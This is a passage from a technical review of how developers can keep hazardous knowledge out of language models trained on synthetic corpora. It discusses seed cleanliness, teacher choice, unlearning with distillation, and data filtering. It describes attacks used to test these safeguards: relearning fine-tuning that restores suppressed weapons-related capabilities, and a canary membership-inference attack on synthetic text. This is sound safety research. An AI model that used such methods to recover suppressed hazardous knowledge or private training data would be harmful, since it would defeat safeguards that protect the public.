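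The pipeline paired similar passages to create connections that no single passage contains. That probably helps a student model learn, but it could also bring together separate parts of a hazardous idea. Reviewing passages one at a time would miss this, so a reviewer would have to consider the pairs as well.

The corpus also contains about a thousand tokens for every token of seed text. Much of the extra text must be repetition, reasoning and translation, and the creative writing and arithmetic account for some of it. The auxiliary models could still have added a lot of material that wasn't in the seed text.

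SYNTH's developers added chemistry and medicine because their student models did badly without them. They weren't trying to exclude hazardous knowledge, but a developer who was would be tempted to do the same whenever a benchmark score looked low.

They report much better results than Kang and colleagues had with synthetic text alone. They trained three 600-million-parameter models with the same design, one on SYNTH, one on English Wikipedia and one on educational PDF documents. The SYNTH model averaged 42% on 22 multiple-choice tests. The other two, which needed extra training to produce valid answers, scored 26% and 25%, about what guessing would achieve. This shows that SYNTH taught a small model to do well on exam questions, a format the corpus contains in large amounts. It doesn't contradict the finding about loss on human-written text, because loss and exam scores measure different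 things.

### How closely the students' knowledge follows the seeds

To test recall, the SYNTH team took 500 subjects from the seed articles and asked each model what it knew about them. Another language model split the answers into individual claims and compared each claim with the Wikipedia article, marking it supported, contradicted or neither. The team reports precision, defined as

$$\text{precision} = \frac{S}{S + C}$$

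where $S$ is the number of supported claims and $C$ the number of contradicted ones. The 13-billion-parameter student had a precision of 82%. OLMoE, a web-trained model that uses about as many parameters for each token and had seen roughly a hundred times as much text, had a precision of 83%.

The team then chose 600 Wikipedia articles that were not among the seeds. It matched them to the seed subjects by page views and by how many were about people, so that fame alone wouldn't explain a difference. The table gives the share of subjects on which each model declined to answer, followed by its precision when it did answer.

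| Subjects | SYNTH student | OLMoE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 500 from the seeds | Declined 20%, precision 82% | Declined 1%, precision 83% |
| 600 outside the seeds | Declined 67%, precision 62% | Declined 7%, precision 81% |
| 302 of those 600, whose titles never appear in SYNTH | Declined 74%, precision 55% | Declined 12%, precision 78% |

The SYNTH student's knowledge follows the seeds closely. OLMoE did almost as well on subjects outside the seeds as on those inside them, so the outside subjects weren't simply harder. In a smaller experiment with a similar result, the team fine-tuned its 600-million-parameter student on text generated from telecommunications articles and technical standards, and the student's accuracy on a telecommunications test rose from 42% to 57%. Both results concern harmless facts, but they come from fully synthetic text, which is rare in this field.

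The high rate of declining is weaker evidence of ignorance than it looks, because a fifth of the questions in SYNTH's main task were meant to teach the student to refuse, correct or hedge. The student could therefore decline even when it knew something about the subject. Since the same training applied to seed subjects, the gap between 20% and 67% still suggests a real difference in knowledge. But for a hazardous subject, a developer would want to know what the student can produce when it cannot decline.

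For 302 subjects whose titles appear nowhere in the training text, the student attempted about 78 answers, and slightly more than half of the checkable claims were right. Some of the correct claims will have been safe guesses, since a name often reveals a person's sex or nationality. Others may have come from seed articles that mention the subject under a different name. The auxiliary models could also have supplied some from their own training, and the published results don't distinguish between these explanations.

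The team checked for one kind of leakage by searching all 78 million documents for the titles of the 600 outside articles. It found 298 of them, with a median of 114 occurrences each. That median is close to the number of times the pipeline reused each seed segment, perhaps because a typical title appeared in a single segment and the auxiliary models kept repeating it, though it could be a coincidence. The team says that these matches carry no facts, and that many are common phrases or parts of other names. It also points out that the pipeline retrieved passages only from the seeds, so the text of the outside articles couldn't have entered the corpus. The auxiliary models could still have added hazardous knowledge memorized during their own training.

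### What the safety score and NuclearQA measure

SYNTH scores as well as Wikipedia on an automated safety rating, and better than the other open corpora in the comparison. The rating comes from propella-1, a family of small language models that label documents on 18 properties. *propella-1* (Idahl, Droste and colleagues, 2026) defines the safety property as a five-level rating of "inappropriate or harmful content". SYNTH's developers plot this rating against "content integrity", which refers to completeness and technical quality rather than safety.

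The tie with Wikipedia shows that the rating is a weak measure of hazardous knowledge. Wikipedia articles contain a good deal of chemistry and biology and still reach the top of the scale, so a corpus could keep all of that science and get the same score. The rating also applies to one document at a time, so it wouldn't register knowledge that a student could assemble from several. The labels are also imperfect. Idahl and colleagues tested their models by measuring agreement with Gemini 3 Pro. Some of the models they used to create training labels refused to annotate problematic documents, so people labelled a small number by hand.

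The SYNTH team marks safeguards as not applicable in the paper's checklist for responsible release. It argues that its models are small and that their training text derives from public encyclopedic sources, and it cites the safety rating as support. Model size is a reasonable argument for these student models, but it would be less convincing for a larger model trained on the same corpus, or for a corpus with more specialised seeds.

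SYNTH's 600-million-parameter student scored 45% on NuclearQA, compared with 53% for Qwen3-0.6B, a model of similar size. The benchmark is less alarming than its name suggests, because it tests whether a model understands nuclear science. For *NuclearQA* (2023), Acharya, Munikoti and colleagues had experts at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory write 100 questions on physics, chemistry, materials and related fields. The tasks include naming the three main subatomic particles and giving the number of neutrons in an atom of a common uranium isotope. About a third of the questions are easy, and three quarters need only a few words in reply. Its successor, *NuclearQAv2* (2026), also tests competence in the science.

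So the 45% score doesn't measure hazard. A civil engineer or a physics student would want a model to answer such questions, and a model could answer all of them without being able to help anyone cause harm. The score also doesn't measure stored facts alone. When the team removed the written-out reasoning from SYNTH and retrained the same student model, its NuclearQA score fell to 35%, while its average on tests of factual recall hardly changed. That drop is at most suggestive, because the team trained each version only once and, with only 100 questions, a score of 45% has a margin of error of about 10 points either way.

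### Testing for facts the auxiliary models add

The recall results are good evidence that seeds can steer what a student memorises. A developer who relies on clean seeds also needs to know whether the seeds are the only source of the student's knowledge, and the results don't show that they are. *It's All Training* doesn't appear to test for unwanted knowledge that the auxiliary models supplied from memory.

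To illustrate its claim, the SYNTH team says that a model trained on articles about elephants doesn't thereby learn about giraffes. That is true if the student model trains only on those articles, but SYNTH's students train on questions and answers written by models whose own training covered giraffes, and some of the questions call for comparisons. An auxiliary model asked how an elephant reaches high branches might well mention how a giraffe does it. Including the seed passage in the prompt makes this less likely but doesn't prevent it. The team itself criticises an earlier method, EntiGraph, because the generated text can introduce claims absent from the source.

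A clean test would vary independently whether a fact is in the seeds and whether the auxiliary models can produce it without them. The student's correct answers would have a different interpretation in each combination.

| | Auxiliary models know the fact | Auxiliary models don't know it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fact is in the seeds | Seeds and memory both contribute | Only the seeds contribute |
| Fact isn't in the seeds | Memory contributes, along with lucky guesses | Only lucky guesses |

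Let $r$ be the share of questions about facts outside the seeds that a student answers correctly. Leakage from memory is then

$$r_{\text{auxiliaries know}} - r_{\text{auxiliaries don't know}}$$

SYNTH's test on outside subjects presumably belongs mostly in the lower left of the table, since the auxiliary models had probably learned about many of those subjects. The team had no student from the lower right for comparison, so nobody can tell how many of the correct claims were guesses.

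Researchers could run the experiment with fairly few resources by using invented facts. They could write a few hundred harmless facts about imaginary animals, keep them out of the seeds, and fine-tune one of two otherwise identical sets of auxiliary models on them. Each set would then generate a corpus from the same seeds with the same prompts, and a new student would train on each corpus. Testing the students with multiple-choice questions would keep them from declining to answer. If the student of the models trained on the facts did better, the facts must have come through those models, because they exist nowhere else.

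Searching the corpora would then show how the student learned the facts. If they appear in the text, a filter could in principle have removed them. If the student has learned facts that never appear there, it must have inferred them from hints or picked up a subtler signal. Repeating the experiment with plain rephrasing and with free generation would also show how much protection the seeds provide under each recipe, which benchmark scores alone cannot show.

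The SYNTH team spent about 6,100 GPU-hours (hours of work by one specialised chip) producing its final corpus and about 840 pretraining the 600-million-parameter student. Producing two such corpora and pretraining two such students would therefore take around 14,000 GPU-hours, but a smaller experiment would probably be enough to detect a large effect.

The invented facts would have to be relevant to the seeds, or the auxiliary models would have no reason to mention them. Hazardous chemistry is close to the ordinary chemistry in a seed collection, so to match that closeness, facts about imaginary animals should be paired with zoology seeds. Models may also mention newly taught facts more or less readily than facts that appeared many times in their pretraining data. A stricter version would use real facts and auxiliary models that had never learned them, but the researchers would first have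 to pretrain a teacher on text that excludes the subject.

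## Choosing the model that writes the text

A teacher can't add a hazardous fact from memory if it never learned the fact. Developers can therefore use the choice of teacher as a safeguard, and they have roughly four options:

- a capable general model trained to refuse dangerous requests
- a smaller model
- a model whose own training data left out the hazardous material
- a model that has undergone unlearning, which is further training meant to remove a capability from a finished model.

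These options can overlap, since a small model can also have filtered training data. Developers can retrain a model or apply unlearning to it only if they hold its weights. If they pay to use a frontier model over the internet, they receive its text but can't change its parameters.

### Teachers that refuse

A capable general model is the easiest choice. It follows complicated prompts and gets more facts right, which matters most in free generation. It also refuses openly hazardous requests, and a seed document it refuses to rewrite probably deserves a reviewer's attention.

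A teacher model that refuses hazardous requests still has the hazardous knowledge, and the prompts used to build a corpus rarely look dangerous enough to make it refuse. For example, if a corpus is meant to exclude facts about Canberra, a teacher asked for an essay on planned cities is unlikely to refuse and may mention Canberra in the essay.

Kaunismaa and colleagues' chemistry result is the closest evidence, because the frontier model that wrote their harmless training text had safeguards.

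Refusal gives even less protection if the student trains on the teacher's probabilities for existing documents. The teacher receives no request that it could refuse, and its predictions for a chemistry paper reflect whatever chemistry it learned in training.

### Smaller teachers

A smaller model can store fewer facts, and the text it writes when rephrasing may be almost as useful as a larger model's. In *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining* (2025), which introduces a rephrasing method called BeyondWeb, DatologyAI had Llama models of three sizes rewrite web pages. It mixed 10 billion tokens from each of these teachers with 10 billion tokens of web text and trained a 1-billion-parameter student on each mixture. The student averaged 45.5% on 14 benchmarks without synthetic text. It scored 47.3% with the 1-billion-parameter teacher, 48.8% with the 3-billion-parameter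 teacher and 49.2% with the 8-billion-parameter teacher, so the 3-billion-parameter teacher provided most of the benefit of the largest one.

DatologyAI cautions that this may not hold for more sophisticated generation methods or harder benchmarks. The company also sells data curation, so independent results are useful. Niklaus and colleagues used Google's Gemma 3 models to turn web pages into maths problems with worked solutions, then trained student models of several sizes. The table gives the students' scores on the combined benchmarks.

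| Size of teacher | Student with 1.2 billion parameters | Student with 6.2 billion parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 270 million | 13.80 | 14.39 |
| 1 billion | 15.31 | 16.85 |
| 4 billion | 15.06 | 16.69 |
| 12 billion | 14.68 | 17.06 |
| 27 billion | 14.76 | 16.69 |

Increasing the teacher's size beyond 1 billion parameters made little difference, except with a complicated prompt that told the teacher to plan before rewriting. With that prompt, a 4-billion-parameter teacher scored 14.58 and a 1-billion-parameter one scored 13.72. Kang and colleagues put the threshold higher. They found that text from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was consistently better than text from a 3-billion-parameter one, but that a 70-billion-parameter model did no better than the 8-billion one and did consistently worse on one kind of rephrased text. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*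 (2026), in a much smaller test, also found that the gains from rephrasing eventually stop growing as the teacher gets more capable. The studies differ on where the improvement stops, but none gives a developer much reason to rephrase with a model larger than about 8 billion parameters.

We can only infer that a smaller teacher would leak less hazardous knowledge, because none of these studies tested the teachers or the students on hazardous subjects. Small models tend to recall facts poorly, so a small teacher should have less hazardous knowledge to add. But size is an imperfect guide, since a small model trained heavily on scientific papers could recall more biology than a larger one trained mostly on conversation.

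Developers could test candidate models for hazardous knowledge and, among those that write well, pick the one with the least. Another experiment by DatologyAI suggests that this might not reduce the student model's performance much. It compared four rephrasing models from different companies, with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Their own benchmark scores ranged from 59.6% to 66.6%, but the students trained on their text all scored within a percentage point of one another, and the best student was trained on text from the lowest-scoring rephraser, OLMo-2-7B.

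The prompt also affects how much it matters whether the teacher lacks hazardous knowledge. DatologyAI gave an 8-billion-parameter teacher fragments of web pages and asked it to continue them. A student trained on the fragments and their continuations scored 46.2%, matching a student trained on twice as much real web text and beating one trained on the fragments twice, which scored 45.5%. The company warns that the teacher had trained on far more text than the students and may have added new knowledge from memory. If the aim is to keep knowledge out of the student, that would be leakage, and asking the teacher to continue a text makes it more likely.

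A small teacher is harder to recommend for free generation, because its limited knowledge makes it safer but also makes its textbooks worse. DatologyAI expects the quality of freely generated text to depend heavily on the teacher's size.

### Traces of the teacher's training data

Text from a teacher model can reveal something about the teacher's training data without repeating any of it. Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) measured this as a privacy risk in *The Canary's Echo*. An organisation with sensitive records might train a model on them and publish only the text it generates, believing that this protects the people in the records. The team tested that belief with canaries, which are unique markers planted in training data to see whether anyone can trace them later.

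1. They prepared 1,000 canaries, each a passage of 30 or 50 words, and added a random half of them to a dataset of film reviews, news articles or pairs of sentences. Each canary they added went in 12 times.
2. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B, an open model, on the result.
3. They prompted the model for new records of the same kind, such as positive film reviews, until they had a synthetic dataset as large as the original.
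4. They gave an attacker only the synthetic dataset and the full list of canaries. The attacker had to work out which canaries the model had trained on.

The best attack simply counted pairs of neighbouring words. Let $C(u,v)$ be the number of times word $v$ follows word $u$ in the synthetic text, $C(u)$ the number of times $u$ appears, and $V$ the size of the vocabulary. The attacker estimates the probability of $v$ after $u$ as

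$$P(v \mid u) = \frac{C(u,v) + 1}{C(u) + V}$$

and multiplies these probabilities along the whole canary. A canary made of common phrases would score highly whether or not the model had seen it. To correct for this, the attacker divides the score by the average score from four comparison models, two of which trained on the canary and two of which didn't.

The table below gives AUC scores. An AUC is the chance that the attack scores a randomly chosen canary the model trained on higher than one it didn't, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. The last column is for an attacker who could also see the probabilities the fine-tuned model gave to each canary. The table uses whichever type of canary the text-only attack detected best.

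| Dataset | Synthetic text only | Access to the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Film reviews | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| News articles | 0.68 | 0.99 |
| Sentence pairs | 0.77 | 0.997 |

So the text carried traces of the training data, but far fewer than the model did. A canary had to appear 8 to 16 times as often in the training data to be as easy to detect from the text as from the model.

Detecting that a model trained on a record is much easier than recovering what the record contained. The attacker in this experiment already had the full text of every canary and only had to decide whether the model had trained on it. Someone who had never seen a canary could not have reconstructed it from the word counts. Training on a canary only slightly changed how often certain words appeared together in the synthetic text. When the model had trained on a 50-word canary, about 29.6 of the canary's two-word sequences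 appeared somewhere in that text, compared with 28.0 when it hadn't. Eight-word sequences almost never appeared in either case.

The experiment shows that a text can look clean to a reader and still depend on particular documents in the teacher's training data. It doesn't show that usable knowledge leaks this way, because a student needs the content itself to learn a hazardous fact.

The team also found that the model memorised the strangest canaries best, but that these left the weakest traces in its text, because a prompt for a film review rarely leads to a string of odd words. A canary with an ordinary opening and a strange ending was easier to detect. For film reviews, a 30-word ordinary opening raised the AUC from 0.67 to 0.76. This suggests that a teacher model seldom produces rare technical details, including hazardous ones, when it is writing about something else, and is more likely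 to when the seed or prompt is close to the subject.

Meeus and colleagues also found a good defence for privacy. They fine-tuned the model with differential privacy, which limits how much any single record can influence the result, and the attack then did no better than guessing. A classifier trained on the synthetic film reviews was still about as accurate as before. But a hazardous fact may appear in dozens of documents in a teacher's training data, and limiting the influence of each document wouldn't stop the teacher from learning it.

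### Teachers trained on filtered data

A surer way to get a teacher model that lacks hazardous knowledge is to keep the hazardous material out of its training data, as *Deep Ignorance* did with its filtered models. Whether the student trains on the teacher's text or its probabilities, the teacher can't pass on an excluded fact unless it has inferred that fact from other material. It also has no hidden capability that a clever prompt could recover.

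The drawback is that developers have to filter the teacher's entire pretraining corpus and then train a model on what remains. The teacher still trains on any hazardous text that the filter misses. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote et al., 2025) calls precise filtering at the required scale impractical, though *Deep Ignorance* shows that developers can filter imperfectly.

There is also a more basic objection, which is that a developer who can filter a corpus well enough to train a clean teacher could train the student on that corpus directly. Training a teacher first makes sense only if synthetic text has some added benefit, such as higher benchmark scores, or if several students will share the same teacher. The results on small rephrasing models weaken this objection, because a clean teacher of 1 to 3 billion parameters costs far less to train than a frontier model.

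Seeds need to be clean even if the teacher model has no hazardous knowledge, because it could copy a hazardous procedure from a seed without understanding it, much as another teacher did with the Porsche intercooler.

### Unlearned teachers

Unlearning requires much less labelled data. Lee and colleagues used labelled examples amounting to less than 0.01% of the pretraining data. But unlearning usually suppresses a capability without removing it, and a few steps of fine-tuning bring it back. Lee and colleagues wanted to know whether a new student that learns from an unlearned teacher has the same weakness.

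For their language test, the unwanted skill was Korean.

1. They trained a model with 100 million parameters on a billion tokens of English and a billion tokens of Korean.
2. They used unlearning to suppress its Korean.
3. They created a student with the same design but random parameters, and trained it to match the unlearned model's probabilities on the original English and Korean documents.
4. They fine-tuned the student on about 8 million tokens of Korean to see how fast it learned the language. This is a relearning test. They repeated it at ten learning rates and reported the fastest relearning.
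5. They ran the same test on the unlearned teacher and on a clean model that had trained only on the English text.

They tried three ways of unlearning. Let $L_{\text{retain}}$ be the usual loss on text the model should still handle. Gradient difference lowers $L_{\text{retain}}$ while raising the loss on the unwanted text:

$$L = L_{\text{retain}} - L_{\text{forget}}$$

Maximum entropy replaces the last term with one that pushes the model towards giving every token the same probability on unwanted text:

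$$L = L_{\text{retain}} + L_{\text{uniform}}$$

The remaining method, called RMU, scrambles the model's internal activity when it reads unwanted text.

Maximum entropy worked well on the teacher, raising its loss on Korean from 3.47 to 12.38 while its loss on English barely changed, from 4.94 to 4.99. A model that spread its probability evenly over the roughly 256,000 tokens in its vocabulary would have a loss of about 12.5, so the teacher's predictions for Korean had become almost uninformative. Gradient difference raised the Korean loss to about 35, which is much worse than guessing. A model can be that wrong only if it still has some information about which tokens are right.

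The unlearned teachers relearned Korean quickly. Their students learned it much more slowly, in some cases almost as slowly as the clean model. Each student started from random parameters and learned only from its teacher's predicted probabilities. The knowledge of Korean left in the teacher's parameters had little effect on those probabilities, which were nearly uniform on Korean documents, so the student had little to copy.

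The arithmetic test used the same design with a 300-million-parameter model, which was supposed to keep addition and subtraction but lose multiplication and division. Maximum entropy cut the teacher's accuracy on multiplication and division from 87% to about 1%, but also lowered its accuracy on addition and subtraction from 88% to 80%. The student again relearned more slowly than its teacher. RMU produced a worse teacher, with 62% accuracy on the wanted operations and 7% on the unwanted ones, and the student trained on it was less robust. The benefit evidently depends on how cleanly the unlearning separates the two skills.

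Another experiment shows why the student has to start from scratch. Lee and colleagues trained both the original model, which knew Korean, and a student with random initial parameters to imitate the clean model. By the end, the original model's probabilities matched the clean model's almost perfectly on both English and Korean text. In the relearning test, the student behaved much like the clean model, but the original model picked up Korean much faster. A model can therefore give nearly the same outputs as a clean model and still relearn an old skill more quickly.

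Even ideal training text therefore won't remove hazardous knowledge that a student model already has. Fine-tuning an existing model on a carefully vetted synthetic corpus can save a developer money, but it may only hide that knowledge, and it could even make it easier to extract. In *Generated Data with Fake Privacy*, Akkus, Poorghaffar Aghdam and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Pythia models on emails that a larger Pythia model had written. Afterwards, personal information from the models' original pretraining data was easier to extract.

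### Mixing old parameters with noise

Training a student from random parameters is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried a cheaper method called UNDO, short for Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs. The student begins as a damaged copy of the unlearned teacher, and then learns to match the teacher's probabilities. The damage follows this formula:

$$\theta_{\text{perturbed}} = (1 - \alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha \beta N$$

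Here $\theta_{\text{suppressed}}$ stands for the unlearned teacher's parameters and $N$ for random numbers like those used to initialize a new model. $\alpha$ controls how much of the teacher is lost, and $\beta$ controls the noise strength. The student starts as a copy of the unlearned teacher when $\alpha = 0$, and from scratch when $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 1$.

For example, suppose a parameter is 0.5, the random number is −0.2, $\alpha$ is 0.6 and $\beta$ is 0.1. The new value is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.06 × (−0.2) = 0.188. Most of the damage comes from shrinking the old value. The team found that $\alpha$ mattered much more than $\beta$, and that shrinking alone could work.

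More damage made the student more resistant to relearning, but it then needed more training to recover its wanted skills. In the language test, even $\alpha = 0.2$ helped noticeably, while the arithmetic test needed at least 0.55. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as robust as retraining from scratch on perfectly filtered data and took 60 to 80% as many training steps. Each UNDO step also requires running the teacher, so the saving in compute is probably smaller than the step count suggests.

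The test most relevant to hazardous knowledge used WMDP, a multiple-choice proxy benchmark for weapons-related knowledge. Lee and colleagues applied unlearning and then UNDO to Gemma-2-2B, for biology and for cybersecurity, and then tried to restore the knowledge with seven kinds of relearning attack. UNDO made the models more resistant in every case.

But this is much weaker evidence than the Korean test. The student was a copy of the teacher with every parameter shrunk by a quarter and no noise added, so it was far from a fresh start. It also lost about five percentage points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and other unlearning methods offered a similar balance between robustness and general ability. With heavier damage ($\alpha = 0.6$, the value the team used for its main comparisons in the small tests), the model scored 25% on MMLU after retraining, which is what guessing gives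 on questions with four options. The team attributes this to a lack of training, since its budget covered only 300 million tokens to repair a model that Google had trained on 2 trillion. A large company could test that explanation by retraining on more tokens.

### When the teacher has to write

All of these experiments trained students to match the unlearned teacher's probabilities on existing documents. None trained a student on text the teacher had written, as happens with a synthetic corpus.

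The results may not carry over to training on written text, even though the text is a noisy sample of the teacher's probabilities and so arguably shouldn't transmit Korean if the probabilities can't. *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation* (2026) notes that the two kinds of training are equivalent only in the ideal case. With limited data and a limited student, they can produce different models.

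The evidence is mixed on whether training on a teacher's probabilities leaks more than training on its text. In *Dataset distillation for memorized data* (2025), students trained on a teacher's probabilities learned something about examples that the teacher had memorised but they had never seen. This agrees with the experiment in which a network learned to read threes without being shown any. In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (2026), Borkar, Chadha and colleagues found a small difference in the other direction, with more leakage from text. They fine-tuned a 12-billion-parameter teacher on a million web passages and counted a passage as memorised if a model, given the first 50 tokens, could recite the next 50 exactly. One student learned to match the teacher's probabilities on the passages, and another trained on text that the teacher wrote when given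 the opening of each passage.

Both students memorised 0.07% of the passages, compared with 0.17% for a model of the same size that trained on them directly. But the student trained on the teacher's written text memorised 50 passages that the teacher had memorised and the directly trained model hadn't, compared with 18 for the student trained on the teacher's probabilities. One possible reason is that the teacher always wrote its most likely next token, so whenever it recited a memorised passage, the whole passage went into the training text. This result is a reason not to assume that written text is always safer, although the numbers are tiny out of a million, both students had already been pretrained, and reciting a passage is different from knowing a fact.

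Generating a training corpus also gives a suppressed capability more chances to resurface than testing does. A teacher that appears ignorant in a test may respond differently to one prompt in a million, and a corpus of billions of tokens takes millions of prompts. Some of those prompts will contain seed passages on related subjects, which could elicit the suppressed knowledge. In subliminal learning, a teacher can also pass on some traits through text unrelated to them, so finding no hazardous content in the corpus wouldn't rule out leakage.

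The obvious experiment is to have an unlearned teacher write the whole corpus, train a student on it from random parameters, and give the student a relearning test. This would take little compute at the scale of the Korean test, since Lee and colleagues pretrained their small models in two or three days on a few GPUs.

No one seems to have published a replication of their main result yet. *DUET* (2026), which proposes another way of unlearning through distillation, includes a related experiment with a teacher whose unlearning had gone so far that it damaged general knowledge. The student distilled from that teacher forgot the unwanted material poorly and lost general knowledge too. This fits the weak arithmetic results with RMU, where the teacher had also lost too much of what it was supposed to keep.

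Unlearning could be a serious problem for biology, because the teacher may also lose related knowledge it needs. Korean and English share little vocabulary, so a model can lose one and keep the other almost intact. Multiplication and addition are more closely related, and in that case the teacher lost some of the skill it was meant to keep. Hazardous biology overlaps with ordinary biology at least as much. A teacher that had thoroughly unlearned hazardous biology might write poor training text about biology in general, and developers would then have to get that text from another source.

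## Filtering the text

Clean seeds and a teacher with little hazardous knowledge make hazardous text rarer in a synthetic corpus, but some will probably still get in. Developers can also run a filter, a program that looks for unwanted text and removes it before the student trains. They can run it on the seeds, the generated text or both.

Researchers have tested filtering more thoroughly than any other way of keeping knowledge out of a model. But in the main studies they filtered text written mostly by people, so applying the results to a synthetic corpus takes some guesswork.

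### How a filter decides

A pretraining corpus can contain hundreds of millions of documents, so a filter has to use little compute per document. *Deep Ignorance* used a quick test to clear most documents and a slower one to examine the rest.

1. A language model read 15,231 papers related to biological threats and listed technical terms that rarely appear in ordinary text. After some pruning, 6,178 terms remained.
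2. A program searched every document for these terms. If it found fewer than two, the document stayed in the corpus. About 92% of the 410 million web documents passed at this point.
3. A classifier, in this case a small language model fine-tuned on 198,184 labelled documents, gave each remaining document a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it was to be unwanted. It read long documents in pieces, and one bad piece was enough to condemn the whole document.
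4. The team removed every document that scored above a chosen threshold.

Building and running all this cost less than 1% of the compute used to train the model.

The classifier's threshold greatly affects how much text is removed. In the smaller, more scientific dataset that the team used for the last stage of pretraining, the keyword search alone would have removed 9.4% of documents. Adding the classifier reduced this to 2.0% at a threshold of 0.5, and to 5.0% at 0.0105, the threshold the team mostly used. The team accepted removing documents that the classifier scored as almost certainly harmless because it preferred losing good text to keeping bad text.

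Two numbers describe this trade-off. Recall is the share of the unwanted text that the filter catches, and precision is the share of the text it flags that really is unwanted:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{unwanted documents flagged}}{\text{all unwanted documents}} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\text{unwanted documents flagged}}{\text{all documents flagged}}$$

Lowering the threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision. On labelled test documents, the keyword search had a recall of 98% and a precision of 44% to 58%, depending on the test set.

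Precision is usually much worse in a real corpus, where unwanted documents are rare. Suppose one document in a thousand is unwanted, and a filter catches 98% of those but also flags 5% of the harmless ones. Then only about 2% of the documents it flags are unwanted. *Deep Ignorance* removed, for example, a report on oil prices and an encyclopedia article about a college basketball tournament, both of which mention the COVID-19 pandemic. The team didn't measure recall or precision on its training data, because labelling enough of it would have been too much work.

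A filter can also remove only part of a document. If a travel blog mentions Canberra once, a document filter has to delete the whole blog or leave the name in. A token filter can replace "Canberra" with a blank marker and keep the rest. A variant called loss masking leaves the word in place but doesn't train the student to predict it. This is riskier, because the student still trains on the words that follow. From "Canberra is home to the Australian parliament", it could learn what to expect after "Canberra" even though it never learns to produce the name.

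### What filtering did to the models

*Deep Ignorance* trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering. It tested them on questions from the biology part of WMDP, excluding those that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second test, the prompt contained only the question, and the model's answer was whichever of the four options it assigned the highest probability. Guessing gives 25% on both tests. The last column shows scores on MMLU, the test of general knowledge.

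| Filter | WMDP, options shown | WMDP, options hidden | MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Keywords only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Keywords, with the classifier added in the last stage | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |
| Keywords and classifier throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing when the options were hidden and somewhat better when they were shown, perhaps because the models had learned tricks for answering multiple-choice questions. The filtered models lost less than two points on MMLU.

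Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, got a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, describe removing text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They pretrained pairs of models on filtered and unfiltered corpora with the same number of examples. Accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. As guessing gives 25%, they report the result as a share of the accuracy above chance:

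$$\frac{33.7 - 30.8}{33.7 - 25} \approx 33\%$$

The 2.9-point drop is well outside the margin of error of 0.4 points for each model. But the filtered model kept two thirds of the unfiltered model's above-chance accuracy, and even the unfiltered model wasn't good at the test. Chen and colleagues found no significant loss on general knowledge, harmless science, mathematics, prose or code at this threshold. They didn't test whether fine-tuning would restore the lost accuracy.

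It is hard to say why the *Deep Ignorance* filter had a larger effect. Its models were better at WMDP before filtering, so they had more to lose. It also removed a great deal of text on a single subject, whereas Anthropic's threshold may have been more cautious. (Anthropic doesn't report how much text it removed.)

### Removing single tokens

A model can learn a surprising amount from short passages. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, was trained on documents selected for being in English, but it learned basic French from the sentence or two of French that some of them contained. Rathi and Radford (2026) use this example in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* to argue for filtering tokens. A document filter would have to delete a large amount of English to remove every such sentence.

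The researchers tried to remove medicine from a corpus of educational web pages while keeping biology. They used medicine as a proxy for hazardous knowledge because small models can learn enough of it for its absence to be noticeable. To label tokens, they applied a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, to an existing model. They found 600 medical features and labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two. They also labelled neighbouring tokens that activated any of these features, so that the filter would remove all of "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter". Labelling the whole corpus this way would have taken too much compute, so they used the labels to train a small classifier that needed less.

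They then trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and compared the compute used for each with what an unfiltered model would have needed to predict medical text equally badly. For the largest model, the unfiltered equivalent would have needed less than 1/7,000 of the compute, or about 1/30 when the comparison was with document filtering. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models got larger.

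The figure of 7,000 probably overstates how well token filtering works, because it measures how well a model predicts medical words, which this filter keeps it from being trained to do. But other tests also suggest that filtering reduces medical knowledge. The largest filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. A judge model found the token-filtered models' written answers to common health questions far less correct than the unfiltered model's, and one answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. The token-filtered models' scores fell slightly in biology but not in other subjects.

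Filtered models may be harder to control, because a model may need to know about a subject to recognise questions it should refuse. Rathi and Radford also tested this, by training their models to refuse medical questions but answer others. The model trained with medical tokens removed refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of other questions. The model trained on filtered documents refused harmless questions nearly as often as medical ones.

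When the researchers flipped some labels at random, even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective. Lowering the threshold compensated for a poor classifier, since it removed nearly all the medical text and left enough other text for a large model to learn from. But the researchers warn that the trend could reverse in models much larger than theirs, which might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses.

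A classifier can also miss text that teaches a subject without appearing to be about it. Rathi and Radford trained their classifier to recognise medical knowledge, as a proxy for whatever improves a model's medical ability. Kaunismaa and colleagues found that harmless chemistry improved performance on hazardous tasks, which suggests that the text a classifier recognises can differ from the text that improves a model's ability.

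### Fine-tuning a filtered model

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can fine-tune it on the subject that was filtered out. *Deep Ignorance* simulated this by fine-tuning its models on 24,453 papers related to biological threats. Each model trained on the papers twice, for about 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, which took 17 hours on two specialised chips. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning far better than models that relied on safeguards added after pretraining. Earlier safeguards of that kind usually failed within a few hundred steps.

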